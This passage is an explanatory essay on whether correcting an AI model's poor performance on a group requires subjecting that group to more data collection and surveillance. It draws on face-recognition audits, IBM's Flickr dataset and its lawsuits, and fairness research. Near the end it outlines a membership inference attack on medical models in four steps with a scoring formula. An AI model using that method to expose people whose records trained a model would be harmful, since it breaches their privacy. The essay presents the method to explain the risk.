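# When correcting a model's failures on a group requires surveilling that group more

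## What is the dilemma, and what kinds of data does it involve?

Many AI systems work less well for some groups than for others, a difference called a performance gap. A face-matching program may confuse Black women with one another more often than it does white men, and a speech recogniser may make more mistakes with an accent that was rare in its training recordings. A common explanation is that few of the training examples came from the group, so the usual remedy is to collect more from its members.

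That remedy also burdens the people it is meant to help. Police, welfare offices or border agencies already watch some of the groups that are scarce in training data more closely than they watch others. A developer who tries to serve these groups better becomes one more party collecting details about them. The problem became widely known through a 2018 audit of face analysis, the automatic processing of photographs of faces, and one company's attempt to act on the audit.

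### An audit and a million photographs

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them. The two researchers first needed suitable test photographs, and the existing collections were lopsided: 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So they gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical scale of skin types. The programs made these errors:

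| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single overall score would have hidden most of this, since the three programs were right on 87.9% to 93.7% of all the portraits. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the programs erred about 47% of the time on women at the darkest step of the scale, which is hardly better than guessing. Poor photographs do not seem to explain the pattern, because Buolamwini and Gebru found much the same thing in the South African portraits alone, where lighting and pose were consistent. They could only infer, though reasonably, that the training data included few darker-skinned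 women, because none of the companies described it.

IBM accepted the inference. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that data sets have a large influence in this area and that IBM had a new model with half a million balanced images and a different neural network. He added that the work had been under way for eight or nine months and was not specifically a reply to the audit. That June, Mojsilovic and Smith (2018), in *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*, named the lack of diverse data as one of the biggest causes of bias. They promised a public training set of more than a million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and reported that the error rate of IBM's service had already dropped nearly tenfold earlier in the year. That improvement came before the public dataset, and because IBM had changed the network along with the images,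 nobody outside the company could tell how much of it came from the images.

The dataset appeared in January 2019 as Diversity in Faces. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, took about 970,000 faces from a public collection of 100 million Flickr photographs. They annotated each face under ten coding schemes, with measures including distances between facial landmarks, symmetry, skin colour, and predicted age and sex. IBM's announcement had also promised identity labels linking several photographs of one person, but Merler and colleagues list none for the set they released. They recognised the privacy problem in its extreme form when they dismissed a dataset with the face of every person in the world as impossible, "let alone the significant privacy concerns." Their safeguard was to use only photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a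 picture. But the photographer grants that licence, and the person in the picture may never have heard of it.

In March 2019 NBC News reported that the faces had come from Flickr. Neither the photographers nor their subjects had expressly agreed to this use (Fortune, *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software*, 2019). IBM defended the project by saying that it aimed to make face recognition more accurate and served research, not commerce (Axios, *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, 2019). Many of the photographs recorded private occasions. In a sample analysed in Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021), the ten most common tags included "party", "family" and "wedding".

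Lawsuits followed under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to inform people and get their written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. One photographer sued IBM on behalf of everyone in the state whose data the dataset contained, asking for $5,000 for each intentional violation or $1,000 for each negligent one. The judge let most of the case proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Other plaintiffs sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Microsoft won summary judgment in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), and Amazon won a parallel case the same day, because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that the companies' use of the dataset took place in Illinois. The law firm Willkie (2022) notes that both companies had downloaded the dataset to see whether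 it would make their products work for a wider range of faces, then decided not to use it. Google settled on undisclosed terms, according to MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025).

By then IBM had left the business, having given up face recognition in June 2020. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) connects the decision with that summer's protests against racism and traces it further back to the 2018 audit. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (2022), Alice Xiang, the head of AI ethics at Sony, attributes the decision partly to the uproar over the photographs and uses the episode as her main illustration of a conflict between privacy and fairness.

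The audit had found that darker-skinned women got the worst service, but the million faces were a broad sample of people in openly licensed Flickr pictures, and Merler and colleagues admit that Flickr's users are themselves a skewed population. The example therefore doesn't fit the dilemma neatly, because most of the people whose faces were collected were not the ones who had been served badly. The problem is harder when a group has to give up more of its own data to be served better.

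### The argument

The harder version can be set out in steps.

1. A model serves one group worse than it serves others.
2. That performance gap is a wrong, and the people responsible for the model should close it.
3. Closing it takes more data about the group.
4. Gathering that data exposes the group to more surveillance.
5. That added exposure is itself a wrong.

So whoever repairs the first wrong commits a second.

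Premises 1, 3 and 4 are factual claims, which evidence can disprove for a particular system. Premises 2 and 5 are moral claims. The argument depends on all five, so a developer who can refute any one of them no longer faces the dilemma.

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish, since an audit can settle it. Premise 2 depends on what the model is for. If a program that guesses people's sex from their faces fails on darker-skinned women, its maker could stop selling it, which is roughly what IBM did. Withdrawal is a much less attractive answer for a program that spots melanomas, because the patients it serves well would lose something they need.

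The argument depends most on premise 3, where "takes" has to mean that nothing else would work. If a better network, a different camera setting or a cleverer use of existing photographs closes the gap, the argument fails. IBM's tenfold improvement at least suggests that the cause is not always simply a shortage of faces. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how the data is collected and what happens to it afterwards. A defender of premise 5 has to answer two objections, that the exposure is for the group's own benefit and that its members may have agreed to it.

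The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. It shows only that collecting more data about a badly served group is not purely a benefit to them. It does not establish which of the two wrongs is worse, and one may well be worth committing to avoid the other.

People often confuse this dilemma with a neighbouring one, which concerns the harm an accurate system can do. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, quoted by Stanford CIS in *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, calls face recognition "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets." Even if collecting the training data burdened nobody, a police system that recognised everyone equally well would be a more powerful tool for watching people. That might be a reason for a group to refuse to be recognised better (current tests of police systems also bear on this question). The five premises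 concern the burden of making a system accurate. For example, an accurate program for reading chest scans oppresses nobody, but the patients whose scans trained it may still have borne some burden.

### Three demands for data

"More data about the group" in premise 3 covers three different demands. People tend to treat them as one, which makes the dilemma look more uniform than it is.

To correct a model's failures on a group, a developer may need group records, group labels and continuing monitoring, or any one of these alone. Group records are examples that come from members of the group, such as faces, voices, scans or conversations. Group labels state which group a person belongs to. Continuing monitoring means repeatedly checking how a deployed system treats the group.

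Developers can collect more records from a group without labelling the individuals in it. Xiang describes work by Facebook researchers, who found that an object recogniser did worse on household items photographed in developing countries because most of its training pictures came from richer ones. The natural fix would be to collect photographs from more homes in developing countries. The developer would have to know which country each batch came from, but would not have to record any householder's ethnicity or religion, and could stop collecting when the batch was complete.

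Researchers can label people in existing records without collecting new ones. Before Buolamwini and Gebru gathered their parliamentary portraits, they assigned a skin type to one photograph of each person in two existing collections, 500 people in the first and 2,194 in the second, and found that both collections were overwhelmingly light-skinned. The labels added a fact about each person that the files had not previously contained.

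Monitoring can also continue without new records or new labels. In August 2018 the follow-up audit *Actionable Auditing* tested new versions of the three companies' programs, along with programs from Amazon and Kairos, using the same parliamentary portraits and their existing skin-type grades. Anyone could repeat such a test with every release without further burdening the people pictured. But the test only shows how a program handles those portraits, and official photographs of cooperative politicians are easy material. To find out how the program treats its actual users, the developer would have to monitor them, which would require new records and new labels.

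Whether the label or the photograph is more sensitive depends on the group. When membership is visible to any passer-by, a photograph may reveal much more than a label. When a person's disability or sexual orientation is private, the label is the sensitive part. Developers also estimate labels they do not have. Merler and colleagues had no entry for race, but measured skin colour and the dimensions of the skull and face as part of a fuller account of how faces differ. Xiang objects that such measurements miss the social side of race and come uncomfortably close to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

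### When does collecting data amount to surveillance?

The word "surveillance" in premise 4 sounds sinister, and the argument is too easy if all data collection counts as surveillance by definition. The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance more carefully, as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. The attention must follow a method and be part of an organisation's ordinary operations, so a chance glance does not qualify. Its purpose must also concern the people being observed.

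Lyon's list of purposes includes protection. A nurse who checks a ward every hour is practising surveillance in this sense, and nobody objects. So showing that some data collection is surveillance does not establish that it is wrong, which is why the argument also needs premise 5.

Consider three ways in which a developer might obtain records of a badly served group.

In the first case, the developer pays two hundred people to spend an afternoon in a studio and photographs them under different lamps. The photographs are personal details and the method is systematic, but it is not routine, since the subjects go home when the session ends. The developer also has no interest in managing or directing them. On Lyon's account, this is not surveillance, though it may still be objectionable, for instance if the pay is poor or the photographs later turn up in a police database.

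A hospital archive is harder to classify. The hospital routinely and systematically observed its patients in order to treat them, so the archive is a product of protective surveillance. Training a model on old scans involves no new observation, but it gives the scans a second purpose and exposes them to people who had no part in the patients' care. Whether the group's exposure increases depends on details such as who receives copies and whether names are removed first. If the hospital also begins asking every patient's ethnicity at every visit to check the model, it has expanded its routine surveillance.

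An app meets every part of the definition of surveillance if it permanently logs what its users do, ties the logs to their accounts and uses them to decide what users see or whom to flag. If the developer keeps the logs to monitor the app because it works badly for a minority, the same logging is both the repair and the surveillance.

These cases differ in duration, purpose, and whether the data stay attached to an identifiable person. The type of data does not distinguish them, since a photograph of the same face could appear in all three. By these standards, the making of Diversity in Faces was systematic but hardly routine, and IBM had no plan to manage the people at the weddings. The complaint against it is better described as a complaint about control, because strangers had measured people's faces without asking, for a technology that those people might oppose.

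### Being seen and being mis-seen

Xiang defines three terms that much of this discussion needs. People are "seen" when images of their face or body are collected and processed to develop a computer vision system. They are "unseen" when neither their own images nor those of similar people were used to develop it. They are "mis-seen" when a system in use performs poorly on them, by failing to detect their face, mistaking them for someone else, or misdescribing what they are doing.

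The first two terms concern development and the third concerns deployment, so a person can easily be both unseen and mis-seen. Xiang thinks many people overlook this. A system can still be used on a group missing from its training data, and police forces have kept using face recognition on people of colour even though it was less reliable for them. In 2019 Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail after a false match and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

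Xiang finds that American courts have taken two concrete harms of being seen seriously. One is identity theft, since someone could use a stored face template to unlock a phone or enter a building. The other is mass surveillance, which can endanger people, for example by letting a stalker learn where someone is, and can have a chilling effect on what people say and do. A less tangible harm, the loss of control over one's own data, underlies both. It includes finding out that one has helped to build a technology one dislikes.

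On the side of being mis-seen she lists four:

- Worse service, as when people whom a face check could not verify for unemployment benefits in Florida had to wait two to six hours for a video call.
- Weaker security, where a face lock opens for a relative who looks similar.
- Misallocation of goods or opportunities, of which wrongful arrest is the gravest case. Xiang also mentions eye-tracking devices that worked less well for Asian participants, which could lead exam software to accuse Asian students of cheating.
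- Demeaning representation, as when Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

Xiang also imagines a day in which a phone, a ticket gate, a café till and an office door all fail to recognise the same person, and the lights finally go out because the building detects nobody inside. She concedes that the scenario is extreme, but uses it to show that failures too minor for any lawsuit could add up to second-class citizenship.

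The law gives people more protection against being seen without consent than against being mis-seen. Xiang points out that some privacy laws count being seen without informed consent as a harm in itself. A federal appeals court accepted that Facebook's creation of face templates without consent invaded concrete privacy interests under the Illinois act, and Facebook settled the case for $650 million. Courts have not been consistent, though, and another federal court dismissed a similar claim against Google because the company had stored the data but not shared it. Being mis-seen gives a person no claim until it causes some further injury that the law already recognises. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match, had to sue over the unlawful seizure and under a state civil rights act. American discrimination law mostly covers fields such as employment, housing and finance,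 so it doesn't cover a phone that won't unlock for its owner. A company that considers only its legal risk will therefore tend to leave a model's failures on a group uncorrected.

Xiang's most important contribution to the argument is an objection to premise 4. She says that computer vision subjects people to surveillance when someone deploys a system, not when their photographs are included in a training set. To identify a stranger, a system compares the new face with a reference set of faces that have names or other information attached. A training set of anonymous faces is nearly useless for that purpose. Adding a thousand Native American faces to the training set would make the system more accurate on Native Americans in general, but it would not put any of those thousand people on a watch list or affect where anyone installs a camera.

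This seems right for a finished collection of unnamed photographs, and it is consistent with what Lyon's definition suggests about Diversity in Faces, but it is less secure elsewhere. Xiang notes that reverse image search has made it far easier to identify an anonymous face, though she holds that the harm then comes from the identification. Group labels make any such identification potentially more harmful, because whoever identifies the person also finds the label. She also grants that the line between development and deployment can break down when a model keeps learning from data about the people it is used on, and in that case she would keep privacy protections.

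Ongoing monitoring makes the separation even harder to maintain. Xiang mostly sets aside images from deployment because, she says, they are generally not useful for making a model fairer. But she also recommends, along with other remedies, stronger legal protection against being mis-seen, which government audits or private lawsuits would enforce. She says the most helpful information for people bringing those suits would be the model's performance across demographic groups. For a system already in use, a fixed set of test photographs can supply only part of that information. The rest would have to come from records of the people on whom the system failed.

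## Does a performance gap always mean there is too little data about the group?

Premise 3 of the dilemma holds that closing a performance gap takes more data about the badly served group. For group records, this is sometimes true but often false. A model may do badly on a group because it had too few examples to learn from. But it may also be too simple for that group, or its inputs may leave out something that matters more for that group than for others. In those two cases, taking data from another thousand people would do little to narrow the gap.

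### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, devised a way of separating these causes. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of the same size. The models will disagree about some people. Take the majority verdict on each person and compare it with the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs. A group's errors then have three parts:

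- Variance is the error that arises when single models stray from the majority verdict, because each happened to see different examples.
- Bias is the error that arises when the majority verdict strays from the best possible prediction. The word has its statistical meaning here and implies no prejudice. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has this fault, however many points one plots.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because the inputs do not settle the answer.

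If N, B and V stand for a group's average noise, bias and variance, the performance gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\text{gap} = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|$$

Differences in noise and variance between groups can have opposite signs, so removing one can widen the performance gap. If one group has 4 points more noise and 3 points less variance than the other, the gap is 1 point. Equalising the variance would raise it to 4 points.

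Adding people to the training data reduces variance, because models trained on large samples tend to agree with one another. It does little for a model that is too rigid, which the developer has to replace with a more flexible one. It doesn't reduce noise either, because that requires measuring something new. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a developer without new information can equalise their errors only by accepting worse predictions than the inputs allow. A new measurement may be fairly harmless, such as a sharper image, or it may mean asking every patient ten more questions, which requires more data from each person but from fewer people than enlarging the sample would.

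Chen and colleagues' experiments gave different answers for different tasks. In one, they used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was largest among managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the census categories explain managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories would help more than data on more women.

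By contrast, their curves for a model that predicted readers' book ratings suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could close the gap completely.

They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, and the groups with less data did not consistently get worse predictions. White patients made up 71% of the data and Hispanic patients only 3.4%, but Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of the five ethnic groups. Black patients died at nearly the same rate as Hispanic patients, and there were more than twice as many of them in the data, yet their error rate was much higher.

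### How much does each further record help?

Even where more people do help, the benefit per person falls. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a scaling law, a formula for how error changes with the amount of data:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The loss measures how badly the model does on group *g*. The first term, the group term, shrinks as the group's own sample size *n<sub>g</sub>* grows. The middle term shrinks as the total sample size *n* grows, whichever group the added people belong to. The last term, δ, is a floor made up of noise and any bias that more data can't remove.

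In an invented example, the group term is 2 divided by the square root of the group's sample size, the floor is 0.08, and the middle term is small enough to ignore.

| Records from the group | Group term | Floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.105 |

Halving the part of the model's loss that shrinks with more data about the group takes data from 1,200 new people the first time and 4,800 the second. If the model's loss on everyone else is 0.07, no number of new people will close the gap, because the group's loss would stay above 0.07 even with unlimited data about the group.

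Rolf and colleagues found roughly a square-root relationship for a task with pictures of animals and vehicles. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, however, they estimated an exponent of about 0.2, at which halving the group term takes 32 times as many records. They warn against taking such estimates literally, because quite different values fitted the same data. In a trial with book reviews, they used a pilot sample of 5,000 to work out the best mix of two genres for a new collection of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The recommended mixes still did better on average than an even split, but a developer who runs only one pilot could get a recommendation anywhere in that range.

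The middle term matters for the dilemma because it allows other people's data to help the group. In the skin-lesion data, older patients' images seemed to help the model with younger patients, but younger patients' images hardly seemed to help with older ones. Other people's data can also make the model worse. The largest study in that collection supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model became better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the remaining studies, with its score rising from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

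### Which groups benefit from a larger share?

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether a model becomes more accurate on a group when that group supplies more of the training data. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They divided each dataset into two groups in several ways, for instance by patients' sex or by the angle of the X-ray. For each division they built 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then retrained an existing model on each set and measured its accuracy on both groups.

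In the three real-world datasets, the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the examples ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group is about 14 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the examples than when it supplies none. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining set contained any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source if it had not been retrained on any from that source.

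The starting model had already been trained on a random sample of everyone, so "none" applies only to the retraining. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times larger. Because every training set was the same size, a zero slope shows that the records need not come from the group, not that more data is useless. That is enough to defeat premise 3.

Neither a group's initial scarcity nor the model's initial poor performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit, though developers usually assume that either one does. Scarcity had no statistically significant correlation with benefit in any of the three datasets, though the correlation came close to significance for the online comments. Initial accuracy correlated with benefit for the X-rays and the comments, but not for the skin lesions. With only 10 to 22 groups per dataset, these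 tests could easily miss a moderate effect, so they don't show that scarcity and poor performance are irrelevant.

Alloula and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, its latent representation. The last layer then uses a boundary in the space of those numbers to separate classes, such as diseased and healthy. If diseased men and women fall in one region of that space and healthy men and women in another, a boundary learned from men will also work for women. If men and women fall in different regions, the developer needs examples of both.

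A network does not need colour to judge whether a digit is odd or even, and red and green digits landed close together. Low and high digits landed further apart. The groups had been equally common, and the network had been equally accurate on them. Leaving out one colour made little difference to accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the low digits badly hurt accuracy on low digits.

To measure separation, they used total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They compared groups separately within each correct answer, so that a difference in how often people are ill would not count. They also proved a limit. Suppose this distance is at most ε, and a developer changes only the mix of groups and retrains only the last layer. Then

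$$|\text{change in the group's accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy doesn't change, no mix can move the group's accuracy by more than 4 points. In the real-world datasets, separation and benefit rose together, and this also held for models trained from scratch. There is some evidence that separation is a cause. When Alloula and colleagues forced an X-ray model to separate groups less, changing the mix no longer made a difference, but overall accuracy also fell from 79% to 74%, which makes this a poor remedy.

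A developer can run the check before collecting any new data, using an existing model and some group-labelled examples they already hold. Alloula and colleagues tried it with two large chest X-ray models. Patients' sex and ethnicity produced less separation than the type of scanner and the angle of view, so they correctly predicted that balancing the data by sex or ethnicity would do little. Balancing by scanner or angle added about 3 points of accuracy, and a hospital can do that without seeking out patients of any particular ethnicity.

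The check works worst for very small groups, because distance estimates from small samples come out too high. In the skin-lesion data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even two random halves appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. The check will therefore tend to exaggerate the need for more data from the smallest groups. The groups were also broad, so a result for white and non-white patients may hide a real need for more data from, say, South Asian patients.

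### When the extra records come from somewhere else

Chen and colleagues had assumed that new examples would resemble the old ones. But in practice, a hospital has often used all its own records and has to get more from other hospitals. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), which Irene Chen also worked on, studied this situation with intensive-care data from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 records, added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one, and measured how the model's performance changed for each ethnic group.

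Adding records often improved accuracy for some patients and reduced it for others. At one hospital, adding records from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy improved for White patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black and "Other" patients, in some cases even when the new records came from the same hospital.

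Tan and colleagues looked for a rule that would pick a good source in advance. Neither raising a group's share of the data nor adding more of its members reliably helped that group, and choosing a hospital with similar patients did not work either. Accuracy tended to be better when the proportion of positive cases that the model predicted for a group was closer to the true proportion. A model that predicts far too many deaths in a group must be wrong about many of its members.

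Some of these swings may be due to chance. Each test set had 400 patients, and at both hospitals just described, one of the groups that did worse made up only about 5% of patients, or around 20 people per test. But adding more records from a group did not consistently help, which casts doubt on the usual remedy of collecting more data about that group.

They also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training so that, for example, about 30% of people given a 30% risk have the outcome. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the most and least helpful sources of added records.

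| | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2% | +6.1% | +2.3% |
| Best source, with calibration | +3.4% | +8.7% | +2.8% |
| Worst source | −4.1% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| Worst source, with calibration | −5.9% | −13.0% | +1.2% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen data combined with calibration generally works best. Their averages support this for White and "Other" patients but not for Black patients, who did slightly better without calibration. With a badly chosen source, calibration made results worse for both minority groups. This may be partly because they fitted the calibration on only 200 records, which would have included few patients from the smaller groups. The "best" source is the one that performed best in the test, so a hospital would have to try several to find it.

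### Cases where more of the group's data helped

Premise 3 still holds in some cases. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found a gap that scarcity could not explain but that extra records from the group still reduced. They trained a network to guess people's ages from photographs in FairFace, a dataset drawn from the same Flickr collection that IBM had used. They gave every ethnic group the same number of faces and the same spread of ages, but the network still did worst on faces that annotators had labelled as Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was also wider than when they trained a separate network on each group. They attribute this to networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first, which puts a group whose pattern is more complex for a given network at a disadvantage when the groups train together.

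Bell and Sagun then put back the Black-labelled faces they had discarded to balance the data, which gave this group about 1.6 times as many faces as each of the others. The performance gap that had remained with equal numbers narrowed against every other group. This is the hardest form of the dilemma, because a developer who narrowed the gap this way would need more data from Black people than from anyone else. But Bell and Sagun also tried showing the network the existing Black-labelled faces twice as often. This narrowed the gap too, though by less, and required no new data.

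There is similar evidence from face detection, the task of finding where the faces are in a picture. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained a detector several times, leaving out one ethnic group each time. Without any Black faces in training, the detector found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test. It found 85.7% of them when Asian faces were left out instead, and 86.5% when Indian faces were. So including Black faces raised their detection rate by two or three percentage points. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not make those faces harder to detect, and the detector found 92% of each. Black faces remained the hardest to detect even when training included every group, so including them helped but did not close the gap. These differences are small and come from three training runs each, and a single annotator judged everyone's ethnicity by eye.

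### Repairs that need no new people

Before asking a group for more records, a developer can try several other things. The easiest is reweighting, which makes each existing example from the group count for more during training. Rolf and colleagues found it most useful when a group was very scarce in the data, but less useful than a better mix of data. It had almost no effect on two tasks and made results worse for the book ratings. Reweighting can increase the penalty for mistakes on fifty people, but those fifty may not show the full variety of the group. It also requires group labels, though some methods try to do without them. Developers can also generate artificial examples, but these have problems of their own.

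Changing the model is another option. Bell and Sagun found that a wider network, or one trained for longer, exaggerated the differences between groups less. Sometimes developers can narrow a gap enough by retraining the model and choosing among the resulting versions. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that retraining on the same kind of data produces models with similar accuracy but quite different selection rates (the share of each group that the model selects, for example for a loan). Selection rates are different from error rates, so this result does not show that retraining would fix a face matcher. But retraining requires no more data from the group, so it seems reasonable to try it before looking for more volunteers.

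If the problem is noise, the developer needs a better measurement. When a camera underexposes dark skin, taking more underexposed photographs won't restore the lost detail, but changing the exposure or lighting can capture it for everybody. Rolf and colleagues make the related point that if annotators systematically mislabel a group, extra examples only train the model more thoroughly on the mistakes.

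Human review can catch errors that a model cannot avoid, if someone can tell which cases need it. It can also create new problems with service, as in Florida, where people waited hours for video calls. Reviewers also have to look at people's files, so review avoids a large new collection of data about the group but subjects its members to more individual scrutiny.

Finally, the developer can withdraw the system. Bell and Sagun suggest that machine learning may sometimes be inappropriate if nobody can guarantee that hidden biases won't develop.

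### "More data will not help" as an excuse

A company that doesn't want to spend money on a small group could misuse all these findings. It could claim that the remaining gap is noise, cite the limits of prediction and keep selling the product. Alloula and colleagues warn that their own work could be used to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups.

Such a company usually could not prove its claim. Measuring noise requires knowing how well the best possible model would do, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this ideal model is typically unavailable, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. Chen and colleagues say much the same, but their method gives outsiders tests they can ask a developer to run. The developer can train on growing portions of the records it already has and plot the group's error. If the error is still falling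 when all the records are used, more records would probably help. The developer can also compare two models on the same group. Noise is the same for both, so if the second does better, at least part of the gap came from the choice of model.

With only a hundred people from the group, the curve may be too erratic to show whether more data would help. Running a small paid pilot with volunteers then seems better than collecting data on a mass scale or doing nothing, although the book-review trial shows that a single pilot can be badly misleading.

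Even if a company proves its point, it has refuted only premise 3. Premise 2 still applies, so the company must give the group a better sensor or a competent reviewer, or withdraw the product.

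## How much more exposure do members of a small group bear?

A developer sometimes needs more records from a badly served group, and according to premise 4, gathering them exposes the group to more surveillance. How much more depends partly on how few people the developer can choose from and partly on what can happen to someone whose record is in a training set.

### The sampling arithmetic

If a group makes up 2% of a population of 10 million, it has 200,000 members. A developer wants 100,000 records, one per person. A random sample would include 1% of the population, and so about 2,000 people from the group. A balanced dataset needs 50,000 people from the group and 50,000 from everyone else. That is 25% of the group but only about 0.5% of the other 9.8 million people, so a member of the group is 49 times as likely to be in the dataset as anyone else.

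If the group makes up a share *s* of the population and a share *w* of the dataset, the ratio is

$$\frac{w/s}{(1-w)/(1-s)}$$

Balance is an extreme target, and Alloula and colleagues found that it often does little good. If the developer settles for making the group 10% of the dataset, the ratio falls to about 5. But the number of records a model needs does not shrink with the group. In the invented scaling-law example, bringing the model's loss down to 0.105 took 6,400 records from the group, which is 3% of a group of 200,000 people but 64% of a group of 10,000.

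Repeated sampling makes the difference larger. If the developer draws a fresh balanced sample every year, about 76% of the group will have been sampled at least once after five years, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Refusals increase it further. If only one person in four agrees to take part, the developer has to approach all 200,000 members of the group to get 50,000 records.

None of this answers Xiang's objection that including someone's unnamed face in a training set does not put that person on a watch list. The ratio of 49 multiplies whatever harm comes from being in the dataset, so if that harm is close to zero, the group's extra burden is small too.

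### Why a model may have to memorise individuals

One possible harm comes from memorisation, a model's retention of particular training examples beyond general patterns. This looks like a fault that better engineering would remove, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model sometimes cannot reach its best accuracy without it. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of example *i* by comparing two chances of getting it right:

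$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

A score near 1 means that the model could not have worked out the label from everybody else's data.

Suppose a skin clinic trains a model on 1,000 patients to choose among ten diagnoses. One hundred unusual presentations each affect one patient in 1,000, and 10,000 extremely rare presentations each affect one in a million. Assume that the model diagnoses a presentation correctly if it has memorised at least one example of it. If the presentation is missing from the training data, the model guesses and is right one time in ten.

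On average, about 37 of the unusual presentations and 10 of the freak ones will appear exactly once in the training data. The 37 account for 3.7% of future patients, so memorising them raises accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points. The 10 account for only 0.001%, so memorising them barely improves accuracy. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the two kinds, since each appears as a single odd patient. A training method therefore has to memorise all 47 patients to gain the 3.3 points.

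Feldman also worked out a larger case, with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall steadily from common to rare. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a model that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than it could be.

These rare kinds don't have to match any category people would recognise. A Black patient with an ordinary chest X-ray may be a typical case, while a white patient with a rare bone disease is not. Feldman's argument also gives a reason to collect more data from a group. Once the clinic has ten patients with the same unusual presentation, the model can learn the diagnosis from any nine of them and no longer has to memorise the tenth.

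### How an attacker can find out who was in the data

Memorisation matters to the people in the dataset mainly because it allows membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether someone's record was in its training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, describe how an attacker uses this:

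1. The attacker gets hold of the person's record, such as a chest X-ray.
2. They train reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and note how confident each model is in the correct diagnosis.
3. They submit the record once to the real model and note its confidence.
4. They judge whether that confidence is more typical of the models trained with the record or of those trained without it.

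If the confidence values in each set follow a bell curve, with means μ and variances σ², the attack's score on that record is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the score is 0.84. Newer versions of the attack need only one or two reference models, which an attacker can download ready-made.

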